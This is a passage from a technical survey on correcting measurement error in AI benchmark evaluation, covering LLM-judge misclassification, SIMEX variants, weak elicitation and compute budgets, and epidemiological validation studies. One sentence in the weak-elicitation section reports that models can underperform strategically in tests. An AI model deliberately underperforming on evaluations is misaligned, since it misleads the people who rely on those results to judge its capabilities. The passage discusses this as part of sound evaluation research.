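where the first term counts false alarms and the second counts misses. An analyst who treats a judge's mistakes as random noise, and only widens the error bars, leaves this bias in place.

*Position* (2025) argues that nearly all widely used static benchmarks rest on classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus an error that averages zero and is uncorrelated with the truth. This is reasonable for the random variation between a model's attempts at a task. If the model solves the task in 20% of its attempts and each attempt is correctly graded as 1 or 0, the scores average 0.2. But a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 would give those attempts an average score of 0.34, and grading more attempts would bring the average closer to 0.34, not to 0.2.

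False alarms and misses cancel at one particular true rate, θ* = (1 − Sp)/(1 − J). Elsewhere the observed rate p satisfies

p − θ* = J(θ − θ*)

so the judge pulls every rate towards θ* and shrinks the gap between any two models by the factor J. With Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.97, θ* is about 23%. A model that fails 2% of the time looks worse than it is, and one that fails 60% of the time looks better, at 55%. The order of the two models is safe as long as the judge has the same Se and Sp for both.

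### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Suppose that 1 means "failure". The answers that the judge labels as failures come from two groups: true failures that it catches, a share Se·θ of all answers, and good answers that it wrongly flags, a share (1 − Sp)(1 − θ). Their sum is the formula for the observed rate given earlier,

p = Jθ + (1 − Sp)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

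If a model has a true failure rate of 2% and the judge has Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.97, the judge correctly flags 1.8% of all answers as failures and wrongly flags another 2.94%. The observed failure rate is therefore 4.74%, more than twice the true rate, and about 62% of the flagged answers are not failures. The estimator subtracts the 3% that the judge would flag even if the model never failed, divides the remaining 1.74% by 0.87, and returns 2%.

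When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. If the analyst believes Sp is 0.98 instead of 0.97, the estimate rises to 3.1%. At 0.96 it falls to 0.9%, and at 0.95 it is negative, which analysts usually round up to zero. Sensitivity matters much less. Using 0.80 instead of 0.90 gives 2.3%.

The correction also costs precision. In the large-sample formula that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives, the variance of the estimate is

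[ p(1 − p)/n + ((1 − θ)Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se))/m ] / J²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled and m is the number that people have labelled too. With n = 10,000 and m = 500, the standard error in the example is 0.93 percentage points, on an estimate of 2%. Nearly all of it comes from the 500 human-labelled answers, so judging more answers would hardly help. An analyst who ignored the judge and simply counted failures among the 500 would have a standard error of 0.63 points.

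The Rogan–Gladen estimator does worse than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate Se and Sp, and doesn't use the failure rate the people found. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's failure rate and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels. Its standard error here is 0.81 points, and a version that gives the judge's labels less weight reaches 0.52. Both versions need the human-labelled answers to be a random sample of all the answers. The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs only Se and Sp to stay the same, so it can use values estimated on other data, at the risk that they have changed.

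### When the wrong label is an input

A judge's label can also be an input to a regression. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much higher a model scores on runs where it remarks that it is being tested. In this invented example, 20% of runs contain such a remark, a judge labels the runs with Se = Sp = 0.9, and its mistakes are unrelated to the score.

The judge labels 26% of the runs as containing a remark. A remark is actually present in 69.2% of those runs and in 2.7% of the others. The fitted slope is the difference between the average scores of the two labelled groups, so it is 0.692 − 0.027 = 0.665 times the true difference. A true gap of 10 points would be estimated as about 6.7 points.

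The classical correction divides this slope by (var(W) − var(U))/var(W). Under classical error, the numerator would be var(X). Here it also includes twice the covariance between truth and error, which is negative and reduces the numerator to (2J − 1)·var(X). The corrected slope is therefore J/(2J − 1) times the true slope. With J = 0.8 this factor is 1.33, so an analyst who knows the error variance exactly still overestimates the slope by a third.

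If two independent judges with the same accuracy label each run, the analyst can estimate var(X) from the covariance of their labels, as with any pair of replicates. That covariance is J²·var(X), while the covariance between one label and the truth is J·var(X), so the corrected slope is 1/J times the true slope, an overshoot of 25%. The overshoot is smaller than with the full error variance of 0.0964, because replicates capture only the 0.090 that varies between judges. The remaining 0.0064 comes from the difference in average error between true 1s and true 0s.

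| Correction | Slope as a share of the truth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Classical, with the known error variance | 1.33 |
| Classical, with two independent labels | 1.25 |
| Regression calibration, with validation data | 1.00 |

Regression calibration works here if the analyst has validation data, because the calibration model then contains the two shares, 69.2% and 2.7%, whose difference is the attenuation factor. The model also can't have the wrong functional form, because the label has only two values. The method fails when the analyst uses replicates in place of the truth. If the two labels came from one judge that repeated all its mistakes, their covariance would equal var(W) and the slope would stay at 0.67.

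Standard SIMEX with the known error variance and the exact extrapolant also gives 1.33. With the default grid and a quadratic extrapolant, it gives 0.995, because the quadratic's usual undercorrection happens to cancel the overshoot. An analyst who tested SIMEX with those settings on only this example would wrongly conclude that it corrects for misclassification.

At J = 0.5 the classical correction divides by zero, and below that it reverses the sign of the slope. Real instruments can have a J that low. In *Functional and Structural Methods with Mixed Measurement Error and Misclassification in Covariates*, Yi, Ma and colleagues estimate that a food questionnaire used in a breast cancer study identified diets with more than 30% of calories from fat with a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.41, which gives a J of 0.30.

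### Misclassification SIMEX

*A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression* (Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre, 2006) introduced MC-SIMEX, the version of SIMEX for categorical data. MC-SIMEX describes the grader with a misclassification matrix Π, which has a column for each true category and a row for each label. For a yes/no judge, the columns are (Sp, 1 − Sp) and (1 − Se, Se).

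1. Choose a grid of exponents λ, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and compute the matrix power Π^λ for each.
2. Relabel every case at random, with the probabilities in Π^λ. The new labels relate to the truth through Π^(1+λ).
3. Fit the main model, average the estimates and extrapolate to λ = −1, as in standard SIMEX. There the matrix is Π⁰, which describes a judge that makes no mistakes.

At λ = 1, the program applies the judge's error process to the labels a second time. With Se = Sp = 0.9, this raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 18%, and at λ = 2 the share reaches 24.4%. It rises by less than 10 points each time because some wrong labels flip back to correct. Each simulated dataset therefore resembles labels from a less accurate judge with the same kind of error, which adding Gaussian noise would not produce.

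A fractional power needs more care. The program splits Π into eigenvalues and eigenvectors and raises the eigenvalues to the power λ. For a yes/no judge the eigenvalues are 1 and J, and the formula in Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, gives Π^λ a false-alarm rate of

(1 − Sp)(1 − J^λ)/(1 − J)

The miss rate has the same form, with Se in place of Sp. Both are valid probabilities whenever J is positive. If J is negative, meaning the labels are worse than chance, J^0.5 is not a real number and the method fails.

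With three or more categories, even a good grader's misclassification matrix Π can have invalid powers. *Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering* (2019) requires that Π^λ exist and be a misclassification matrix for every λ ≥ 0. Lederer and Seibold include a three-category matrix that fails their software's check. If the categories are the marks "fail", "partial" and "pass", this matrix describes a grader that is 70% to 80% accurate in each category and never confuses "fail" with "pass". Applying Π^0.5 twice must give Π. But if one application can turn "fail" into "partial" and "partial" into "pass", two will sometimes turn "fail" into "pass", which never happens under Π. To cancel this, Π^0.5 has to contain a probability of −0.6%, which no program can simulate. The powers 1, 1.5 and 2 of this matrix are valid.

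Lederer and Seibold's package can replace such a matrix with a nearby one whose powers are valid. *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate* (2025) instead drops the grid points where the power is invalid. An analyst with a three-point or five-point grading scale should check whether the matrix's powers are valid before running the method, because small validation samples often contain no examples of the rarest confusions, which leaves zeros in the matrix.

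The extrapolant remains a source of bias. Küchenhoff and colleagues recommend either a quadratic or a log-linear curve, exp(a + bλ). In the labelled-runs example, both recover about 90% of the true slope. If half the runs had contained a remark, the slope would have been J^(1+λ) times the true slope, so the log-linear curve would have been exact.

Küchenhoff and colleagues also simulated logistic regressions with 1,000 cases and a true coefficient of 1. The table gives their average estimates for Se = Sp = 0.8, when the analyst knows the matrix exactly.

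| Misclassified variable | No correction | Quadratic | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Input | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Both, with a confounder in the model | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The default quadratic fails to recover almost a third of the effect when both variables have errors. The log-linear curve does better on average, but its estimates vary more. With both variables misclassified and no confounder, their standard deviation was 0.37, compared with 0.27 for the quadratic and 0.13 without correction.

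The same paper applies the method to a dental study in Flanders, which asked whether decay in a child's milk molar predicts decay in the permanent molar beside it. Compared with an expert, the examiners missed 12% of decayed milk molars and 15% of decayed permanent ones. The uncorrected odds ratio was 3.3, and correcting both variables raised it to 5.2. The 15% comes from four missed teeth out of 26, so the corrected odds ratio is uncertain.

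For some problems an exact method makes the extrapolation unnecessary. For a plain rate the Rogan–Gladen estimator is one. For a misclassified input, Yi and colleagues give a weighting that works in many regressions. Let f(1) and f(0) be what a case would contribute to the fitting equations if its true label were 1 or 0. A case labelled 1 contributes

[ Sp·f(1) − (1 − Se)·f(0) ] / J

and a case labelled 0 contributes the mirror image. With Se = Sp = 0.9 the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. Averaged over the judge's mistakes, each case then contributes what its true label would have contributed. Applied to a simple average, the weighting gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator. When a continuous input was noisy as well, Yi and colleagues combined the weighting with SIMEX or regression calibration for that input. In their simulations of logistic regression, both combinations reduced the bias without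 removing it.

### One-sided error in an outcome

A continuous outcome can also have an error that points mostly one way. Millimet and Parmeter (2019), in *Accounting for Skewed or One-Sided Measurement Error in the Dependent Variable*, give the example of deaths in civil conflicts, which official sources tend to undercount. They write the recorded outcome as the true one minus a shortfall u that is never negative. If the average shortfall is the same everywhere, the regression line moves down and keeps its slope. If the average shortfall varies with the input x, the fitted slope in a large sample is

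b − cov(u, x)/var(x)

For example, suppose the best models' true score on a benchmark rises by 2 points a month. A constant shortfall of 5 points leaves the measured trend at 2 points a month. A shortfall that grows by half a point a month reduces the measured trend to 1.5 points, and more data will not reveal the difference.

Bias in the slope comes from the average error changing with the input x. Skewed error can cause this because, in most families of skewed distributions, a wider spread also means a larger average, so if the spread of the error varies with x, the average does too. Skewness alone does not bias the slope, and a symmetric error centred on zero can vary in spread without causing bias.

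Millimet and Parmeter simulated a regression with two inputs, each with a true slope of 1, and a one-sided error whose spread depended on both. Even when the error's variance parameter was a tenth of the variance of the ordinary scatter, the 95% intervals from ordinary regression contained the true slopes less than 10% of the time. In the simpler of their two designs with varying spread, the fitted slopes were still close to the true ones, at about 0.92 and 1.06, and the intervals missed because a sample of 10,000 made them very narrow. When the two variances were equal, the slopes were about 0.75 and 1.18, which is a serious error.

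Instrumental variables, a common remedy for measurement error in economics, do not help, because any variable related to x is also related to the average shortfall. Millimet and Parmeter test two alternatives. The first, stochastic frontier analysis, treats the residual as Gaussian scatter plus a one-sided part and uses the skewness of the residuals to separate the two. The second fits the average shortfall as an exponential function of the inputs and makes no assumption about the shortfall's distribution. The frontier model worked well when its assumptions held. The exponential method held up better when the spread was modeled wrongly, but with 100 cases it did worse than ordinary regression even when its model was correct. Few trends in AI capability include as many as 100 models, so neither method helps much with them.

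### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation produces this kind of shortfall. Let X be the score a model would get with the best prompts, tools and computing budget, and W the score it gets in a particular test. Apart from sampling noise, W cannot exceed X. The size of the error depends on which score the reader wants to know. A score obtained with a small budget may accurately measure what the model does with a small budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without a stated elicitation method is a claim about a test configuration. It also cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agentic tasks, elicitation affected results much more than model version did.

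*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, lists several mundane causes that the platform's team has since fixed. A phrase in the prompt lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the team noticed because Google had reported a much higher score. Another model kept running into its token limit until the team enabled a missing parameter.

The computing budget has a larger and more systematic effect. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the number of tokens that agents could use on each task. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On software engineering benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget,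 so the budget probably lowered scores there only slightly.

The shortfall also depends on the true value. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, so a fixed budget first cuts off the longest tasks, which separate the best models from the rest. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of cybersecurity task that a frontier model completes 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

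Giving every model the same budget does not solve this, because the shortfall can still differ between models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of compute, and controlling for the compute range and test protocol when comparing generations of models. It also warns that a curve may be flat either because extra compute does not help with the task or because the protocol prevents the model from using it.

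If a measured score is a lower bound, even a weak test can show that a model reaches a danger threshold, but a model that falls short in the test may still be able to reach it. A confidence interval around the score does not account for this possibility because it describes only sampling noise. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions. It adds that models can underperform strategically in tests, a shortfall that better prompts may not remove. The difference between two models' scores is a bound on the true difference only if the analyst knows which model has the larger shortfall.

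A lower bound also needs less data than an average, because a single verified success can show that a model is able to do a task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only average performance requires large samples. With few tasks, researchers can step in by hand when a CAPTCHA or a broken server stops the agent for reasons unrelated to its ability.

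A stronger test on a subset of tasks is the closest substitute for validation data. An evaluator can run a sample of tasks at a very high budget, estimate how those scores relate to the low-budget ones, and use that relationship to correct the scores on the remaining tasks, much as in regression calibration. The high-budget scores may also be too low, so this may correct only part of the shortfall. AISI lists how to predict high-budget performance from low-budget runs as an open question.

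Searching for the best elicitation can also bias a score upward. If an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the highest of the ten will average nearly 8 points above the true value. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for this bias and for the downward bias of testing one model once. Across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, it estimates that ideal selection among models and repeated attempts would cut the error rate of the best single model by 82% at the same cost. That figure assumes an oracle that always picks the right answer when one is available, so it is closer to an upper bound on what users could achieve. An evaluator can avoid the upward bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

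## Simulations and validation data from epidemiology

The theory gives large-sample answers for errors of a known form. In a simulation, researchers also know the true answer, so they can measure how far each correction misses it in a sample of realistic size. Validation studies show the kind of error people make when they report their weight, diet or exercise, which simulations cannot do. Epidemiologists have done most of both kinds of work.

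### Heavy-tailed error in a logistic regression

Spicker and colleagues ran four main simulations to compare standard SIMEX with their nonparametric version, which adds observed errors instead of Gaussian noise. In the first, each of 5,000 cases has a Gaussian true value with variance 2 and a yes/no outcome whose probability follows a logistic curve with slope −1. The analyst averages two readings per case and uses the ratio extrapolant. The errors follow a t-distribution, whose tails become lighter as the degrees of freedom rise. Each row below summarises 200 simulated datasets, and coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true slope.

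| Degrees of freedom | Error variance after averaging | Bias, standard SIMEX | Bias, nonparametric | Coverage, standard | Coverage, nonparametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | −0.108 | −0.005 | 20% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.111 | 0.002 | 17% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.116 | 0.005 | 11% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.63 | −0.119 | 0.002 | 10% | 94% |
| 30 | 0.54 | −0.120 | 0.001 | 10% | 95% |

The last row contradicts the idea that heavy tails ruin standard SIMEX, although the results appear to support it strongly. A t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom is almost Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.23. If heavy tails caused the bias, it should nearly vanish there, but it is slightly larger than at 3 degrees of freedom.

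The extrapolant is an unlikely cause too. The error variance falls by almost two thirds from the first row to the last, which should shrink any extrapolation bias. The ratio form also suits this problem. If we approximate the logistic curve by a Gaussian one, standard SIMEX should miss the true slope by less than 0.01 when the error is Gaussian with a variance of 0.54. Most of the 0.12 therefore probably comes from some detail of how the standard method was set up. The nonparametric method clearly worked well in this design, but the comparison provides little evidence about how heavy tails affect the standard method.

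### The fourth moment in finite samples

The second simulation reuses the version of the fourth-moment example whose correct answer is 1,273. The analyst averages two readings per case, each with t-distributed error on 5 degrees of freedom. The last two columns give each method's mean squared error as a multiple of the mean squared error an analyst with the true values would get.

| Cases | Bias, no correction | Bias, standard SIMEX | Bias, nonparametric | Relative error, standard | Relative error, nonparametric |
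|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 148 | 10 | −12 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 152 | 34 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 148 | 37 | −1 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 149 | 35 | 0 | 39 | 1.5 |

With 100 cases, even an analyst who had the true values would typically be off by 186, so a leftover bias of 35 would hardly matter. With 100,000 cases, the typical error falls to about 6, so the same bias would account for most of the error.

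Theory predicts a bias of 149 without correction, about 2 with standard SIMEX and 0 with the nonparametric version. The simulation matches the first and last predictions, so the data were evidently generated as described. But standard SIMEX had a bias of 35 in the simulation, and the shape of the error accounts for only about 2 of that.

If the extrapolant was quadratic, the choice of noise levels cannot explain the rest, because the curve in this example is exactly quadratic. A straight-line extrapolant would push the estimate below the truth, not above it. The added noise may have had the wrong variance. Taken literally, the paper's formula for standard SIMEX adds noise with the variance of a single reading to the average of two, but that would give a bias of about −141. Noise with a variance of 0.64 instead of the correct 0.83 would give a bias of 35. Spicker and colleagues do not report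 how they estimated the variance for standard SIMEX or which ten noise levels they used, so the cause is unknown. The same mistake would not obviously explain the logistic study because, if both tables define bias as the estimate minus the truth, standard SIMEX overcorrected there but undercorrected here.

The paper's appendix tests the value of a third reading. With 15,000 cases and errors from a contaminated Gaussian (a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian), a third reading cut the nonparametric method's mean squared error from 4,075 to 2,012. Doubling the number of cases cut it slightly less, to 2,131. When the error was purely Gaussian, a third reading made almost no difference (279 compared with 270). Heavy tails therefore make repeated readings more valuable, which is consistent with the theory.

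The appendix also includes a test of a method for calculating intervals that is faster than the bootstrap. The method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 500 cases, and between 93% and 96% of the time with 5,000 or more.

### Laplace and skewed errors with validation data

The third simulation uses validated cases instead of replicates. The true values follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the error is Laplace, and the main model is again logistic. This table gives the mean squared error of the slope with 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are validated.

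| Error SD ÷ true SD | No correction | Standard SIMEX | Nonparametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.103 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.726 | 0.257 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.86 | 58 |

When the error is a tenth as variable as the truth, no correction is needed. In the middle rows the nonparametric method does far better than standard SIMEX, but in the last row it fails badly. Spicker and colleagues varied both the total number of cases and the share validated, and their results show that this failure depends on the number of validated cases. The next table gives the nonparametric method's mean squared error, with a range where two designs had the same number of validated cases.

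| Validated cases | Error as variable as the truth | Error twice as variable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,917 | 53 |
| 100 | 101 | 190 |
| 500 | 0.07–0.09 | 125–191 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 58 |
| 5,000 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.09–0.10 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With 5,000 validated cases, the results were almost the same whether the main sample had 10,000 cases or 100,000. The enormous values probably come from a few datasets in which the ratio curve a + b/(c + λ) had a c close to 1, which sends the curve to infinity near λ = −1. Spicker and colleagues note that such failures are easy to spot because the estimates are absurd. Standard SIMEX uses the validated cases only to estimate the error variance, and it was almost as accurate with 50 of them as with 50,000. It is biased but stable, so it may be the better choice for an analyst with a few hundred human labels and very noisy data.

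This study has no version with Gaussian error, so it can't show directly how much of standard SIMEX's bias comes from the Laplace shape, but the nonparametric results allow a rough estimate. When the error is as variable as the truth, the nonparametric method's mean squared error stays near 0.03 however many cases are validated, which implies a lasting bias of about 0.18. This method uses noise of the right shape, so that bias must come from the extrapolant. Standard SIMEX has a bias of about 0.50, compared with about 0.85 without correction. If the extrapolant also adds 0.18 to standard SIMEX's bias, the remaining bias of roughly 0.3 comes from the shape of the error and whatever caused the excess bias in the first two studies.

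A further simulation in the appendix uses strongly skewed, exponential errors that are slightly more variable than the true values, with 5,000 of 100,000 cases validated. Estimates of the true slope, −1.25, were typically off by 0.81 without correction, 0.40 with standard SIMEX and 0.09 with the nonparametric method. Repeated measurements would not have been enough here, because each would have had a skewed error.

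### Gaussian error that depends on the truth

The fourth simulation is the most informative because it changes how the error depends on the truth while keeping the error's shape Gaussian. The true values have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. At each true value X, the error is Gaussian with mean ρ(X − 1) and variance 1. With ρ = 0.5, for example, a case whose true value is 2 units above the mean gets a reading 3 units above it on average. There are 1,000 cases, 200 of them validated, and the true logistic slope is −1.

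Spicker and colleagues adapt their method by smoothing the validated pairs to estimate how the error is distributed at each true value X. Where X is unknown, the program first draws a plausible X given the reading W, then an error given that X. A shortcut is to draw the error directly given W. The last row of the table shows a simpler alternative, which replaces each reading with draws of X given W and averages the results. The table's entries are mean squared errors of the slope.

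| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SIMEX | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.222 |
| Errors drawn given X | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Errors drawn given W | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Draws of X given W | 0.183 | 0.070 | 0.034 | 0.011 |

With independent Gaussian error, standard SIMEX was the best of the four methods. With ρ = 0.5 its mean squared error was more than five times as large, although the error was still Gaussian. A straight-line model explains most of the increase. In that model, subtracting the whole error variance gives a slope of (1 + ρ)/(1 + 2ρ) times the truth, which is 75% of it at ρ = 0.5 and 67% at ρ = 1. The squared shortfalls are 0.06 and 0.11, close to the simulated mean squared errors. With ρ = J − 1, the formula becomes J/(2J − 1), which applies to misclassified labels. The classical correction undershoots when ρ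 is positive and overshoots when ρ is negative, as it always is for labels.

Drawing the errors given X worked well at every value of ρ. It did slightly worse than standard SIMEX when the error was independent of X, because it estimated a relationship that didn't exist. The comparison did not include ordinary regression calibration, but with validated cases that method should also handle error that depends on X.

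### Self-reported weight in the Korean ageing study

Spicker and colleagues then applied the methods to the Korean Longitudinal Study of Aging, which follows South Koreans aged 45 and over. They asked how body mass index (BMI) relates to high blood pressure in 9,842 people, after adjusting for age. Most participants reported their own height and weight. For 505 of them, the study also had clinical measurements, which serve as the true values.

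The errors in the validated cases depart from the classical Gaussian model in two ways. They are not normally distributed, with an excess kurtosis of 2.05 and a negative skew, and they are correlated with true BMI (−0.464). Heavier people tended to under-report their BMI and lighter people to over-report it. The standard deviation of the errors was about 0.9 times that of true BMI.

| Method | Extrapolant | Slope per BMI unit | Standard error |
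|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Standard SIMEX | ratio | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Nonparametric, error independent of BMI | ratio | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Nonparametric, errors drawn given true BMI | quadratic | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| Nonparametric, errors drawn given true BMI | ratio | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Nonparametric, errors drawn given reported BMI | quadratic | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| Nonparametric, errors drawn given reported BMI | ratio | 0.061 | 0.038 |

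An extra 5 units of BMI is associated with 16% higher odds of high blood pressure if the slope is 0.030, and 37% higher odds if it is 0.063.

Spicker and colleagues trust the estimates that model the dependence, and conclude from the ratio-form versions that the other methods badly underestimated the effect. Underestimation is plausible, but the conclusion depends on the extrapolant. With a quadratic, modelling the dependence gives a slope of 0.049, the same as standard SIMEX with the ratio form. Among the nonparametric estimates with the ratio form, allowing for dependence raises the slope by more than 0.02. Switching from the quadratic to the ratio form raises it by 0.012 to 0.014, so the two choices have effects of similar size. The true slope is unknown, and each of these differences is smaller than the larger standard error of the two estimates being compared.

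The published summary figures allow a rough check by regression calibration. A correlation of −0.464 and a ratio of 0.898 imply a ρ of about −0.42 and a calibration slope of 0.60. If age is ignored, the corrected slope is then 0.030/0.60 = 0.050. SIMEX with the right extrapolant should subtract the whole error variance, which by the same figures would give a slope of about 0.175. Standard SIMEX gave a much smaller slope, so either it removed much less than the full error variance or the ratio of 0.898 was calculated in some other way. Its agreement with the calibrated value of 0.050 is probably a coincidence. An analyst with 505 validated cases would do better to start with regression calibration, which uses them directly and needs no extrapolation.

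### Foods that people rarely eat

Diet studies produce some of the least Gaussian data in epidemiology. *Regression calibration when foods (measured with error) are the variables of interest* (Fraser and Stram, 2012) examines the method's assumptions for foods whose true intakes are often skewed, contain many zeros and follow no standard distribution. The usual reference measurement is a 24-hour recall, in which a person lists everything they ate the day before. Someone who eats 200 grams of spinach every tenth day has an average intake of 20 grams a day, but their recalls will show 0 grams nine times out of ten and 200 grams the other time.

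The error in such a recall is extremely skewed, and its size depends on how much the person usually eats. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* lists both features as violations of the classical model and reports that most researchers respond by transforming the data. But if people remember correctly, each person's recalls still average to their usual intake, and regression calibration requires little more than that of its reference measurement. Regressing recalls on questionnaire answers estimates the average true intake at each answer, and neither the skew nor the zeros biases this estimate, provided the regression has the right form.

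Getting the form right is harder, because many zeros usually make the relationship curved. A two-part calibration model handles this by multiplying the predicted probability that a person eats the food on a given day by the predicted amount eaten on such days. *Use of Two-Part Regression Calibration Model to Correct for Measurement Error* applies this model to three groups of vegetables in EPIC, a large European study of diet and cancer, with only one recall per person. The correction made the association between vegetable intake and mortality about three times as strong in each group.

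A threefold change shows that the error was large, but it doesn't show that the corrected figure is right. The method needs an unbiased reference, but a recall is also a self-report. If people who exaggerate their vegetable intake on the questionnaire also do so in the recall, the two measurements will agree too well and the correction will be too small. The original two-part model also assumes that everyone eats the food occasionally, so it cannot represent people who never eat it.

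### Misclassified labels in content analysis

Communication researchers have the same problem as AI evaluators who use a judge. A classifier labels many thousands of news articles or comments, people label a few hundred of them, and the labels go into a regression. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) simulates four versions of this situation, with 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 have human labels. The classifiers were deliberately poor, with accuracies between 72% and 74%.

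In the table below, "consistent" means the estimates centre on the true slope given enough data. Multiple imputation fills in the missing human labels many times with plausible values and pools the results. The version of regression calibration tested here averages its estimate with the one from the human-labelled cases.

| Misclassified variable | Errors also depend on | No correction | Regression calibration | Multiple imputation | Maximum likelihood |
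|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | nothing else | too close to zero | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Input | the outcome | wrong sign | biased | consistent | consistent |
| Outcome | nothing else | biased | not designed for this | biased | consistent |
| Outcome | an input | severely biased | not designed for this | biased | consistent |

The most useful comparison is between the first two rows, where the classifiers were 72% and 74% accurate. In the first row, the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to the outcome, and the uncorrected slope was too small, as the attenuation formula predicts. In the second, the mistakes were related to the outcome, and the uncorrected slope had the wrong sign, even though the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the part of the outcome that the model left unexplained was only −0.17. Accuracy would not have revealed this problem,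 because the more accurate classifier gave the worse slope estimate.

Regression calibration fails in the second row because it requires non-differential error. With few human labels, it was nearly as bad as no correction. Multiple imputation works there because it can use the outcome to predict the missing labels, but it gained less precision from the extra unlabelled cases. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that multiple imputation fails when the outcome is misclassified because it treats the data as jointly Gaussian, which yes/no data never are. This is one of the few cases in the literature where a Gaussian assumption seems to cause an outright failure.

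Maximum likelihood, the method they recommend, models the classifier's mistakes explicitly. Take a misclassified input X with label W and outcome Y. A case that nobody has labelled by hand contributes

P(X=1)·P(Y | X=1)·P(W | X=1, Y) + P(X=0)·P(Y | X=0)·P(W | X=0, Y)

to the likelihood, and a human-labelled case contributes only the term for its known X. The last factor in each term is the probability of the classifier's label given the truth and the outcome, so the method can learn from the human labels that the errors are differential. It is consistent only if the analyst specifies that error model correctly, for example by including any interaction that matters.

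Using the human labels alone also gave consistent estimates in all four situations, but with less precision. In the last situation, maximum likelihood did much better than the human labels alone only when the dataset was large. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to analyse the human labels first and to use a classifier only if the result is too imprecise. They left out SIMEX because they considered it unnecessarily complicated when human labels are available. In their simulations, they assumed that human labels were perfect. They also chose the strength of the dependence, so the results cannot show how often real classifiers behave this way.

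One real example involves Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's parent company, which labelled 448,000 comments from news sites with 92% accuracy. Judged against the majority view of human annotators, it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they mentioned racial or ethnic identity. The correlation between its errors and such mentions was 0.12. In a regression that predicted toxicity from likes and identity mentions, the classifier's labels produced a small negative effect of likes that did not appear with the human labels. With hundreds of thousands of comments, even a small bias can look statistically significant.

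An analyst can test for this kind of error before choosing a correction. One way is to predict the classifier's label from the human label and the error-free inputs, then add the outcome and see whether the prediction improves. Few researchers test for such error or correct it. Among 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported measures of classifier performance such as precision and recall, but only one corrected its results.

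### Carrying a calibration to another population

Analysts often borrow a calibration from another study because validating their own cases would cost too much. Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*, work out what the two populations must have in common for the calibration to transfer. They assume that the instrument makes the same kind of error in both. Even so, the calibration may not transfer, because the regression of the true value X on the measured value W depends on how much X varies in the population as well as on the instrument.

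In the invented example of task lengths, with a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, a calibration slope of 0.8 corrected the fitted slope from 4 points to 5. If the analyst instead borrows a calibration from a more uniform set of tasks, whose true lengths have a variance of 2, the calibration slope is 2/3 and the corrected slope is 6. If the calibration comes from a more varied set, with a variance of 8, the calibration slope is 0.89 and the corrected slope is 4.5.

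Li and colleagues prove that only the variance of the true values, after adjusting for any other inputs in the model, has to match. The mean and shape of their distribution can differ. They checked this in simulations with 10,000 cases in the main study, 500 in the validation study and a true slope of 1. The percentages are relative biases.

| Validation population | Linear model | Logistic model |
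|---|---|---|
| Same as the main study | 0.4% | −1.1% |
| Same variance, strongly skewed instead of Gaussian | 1.0% | −0.8% |
| Variance 1.2 times as large | −9.6% | −5.5% |
| Variance 1.5 times as large | −19.5% | −9.7% |
| No correction | −59% | −27% |

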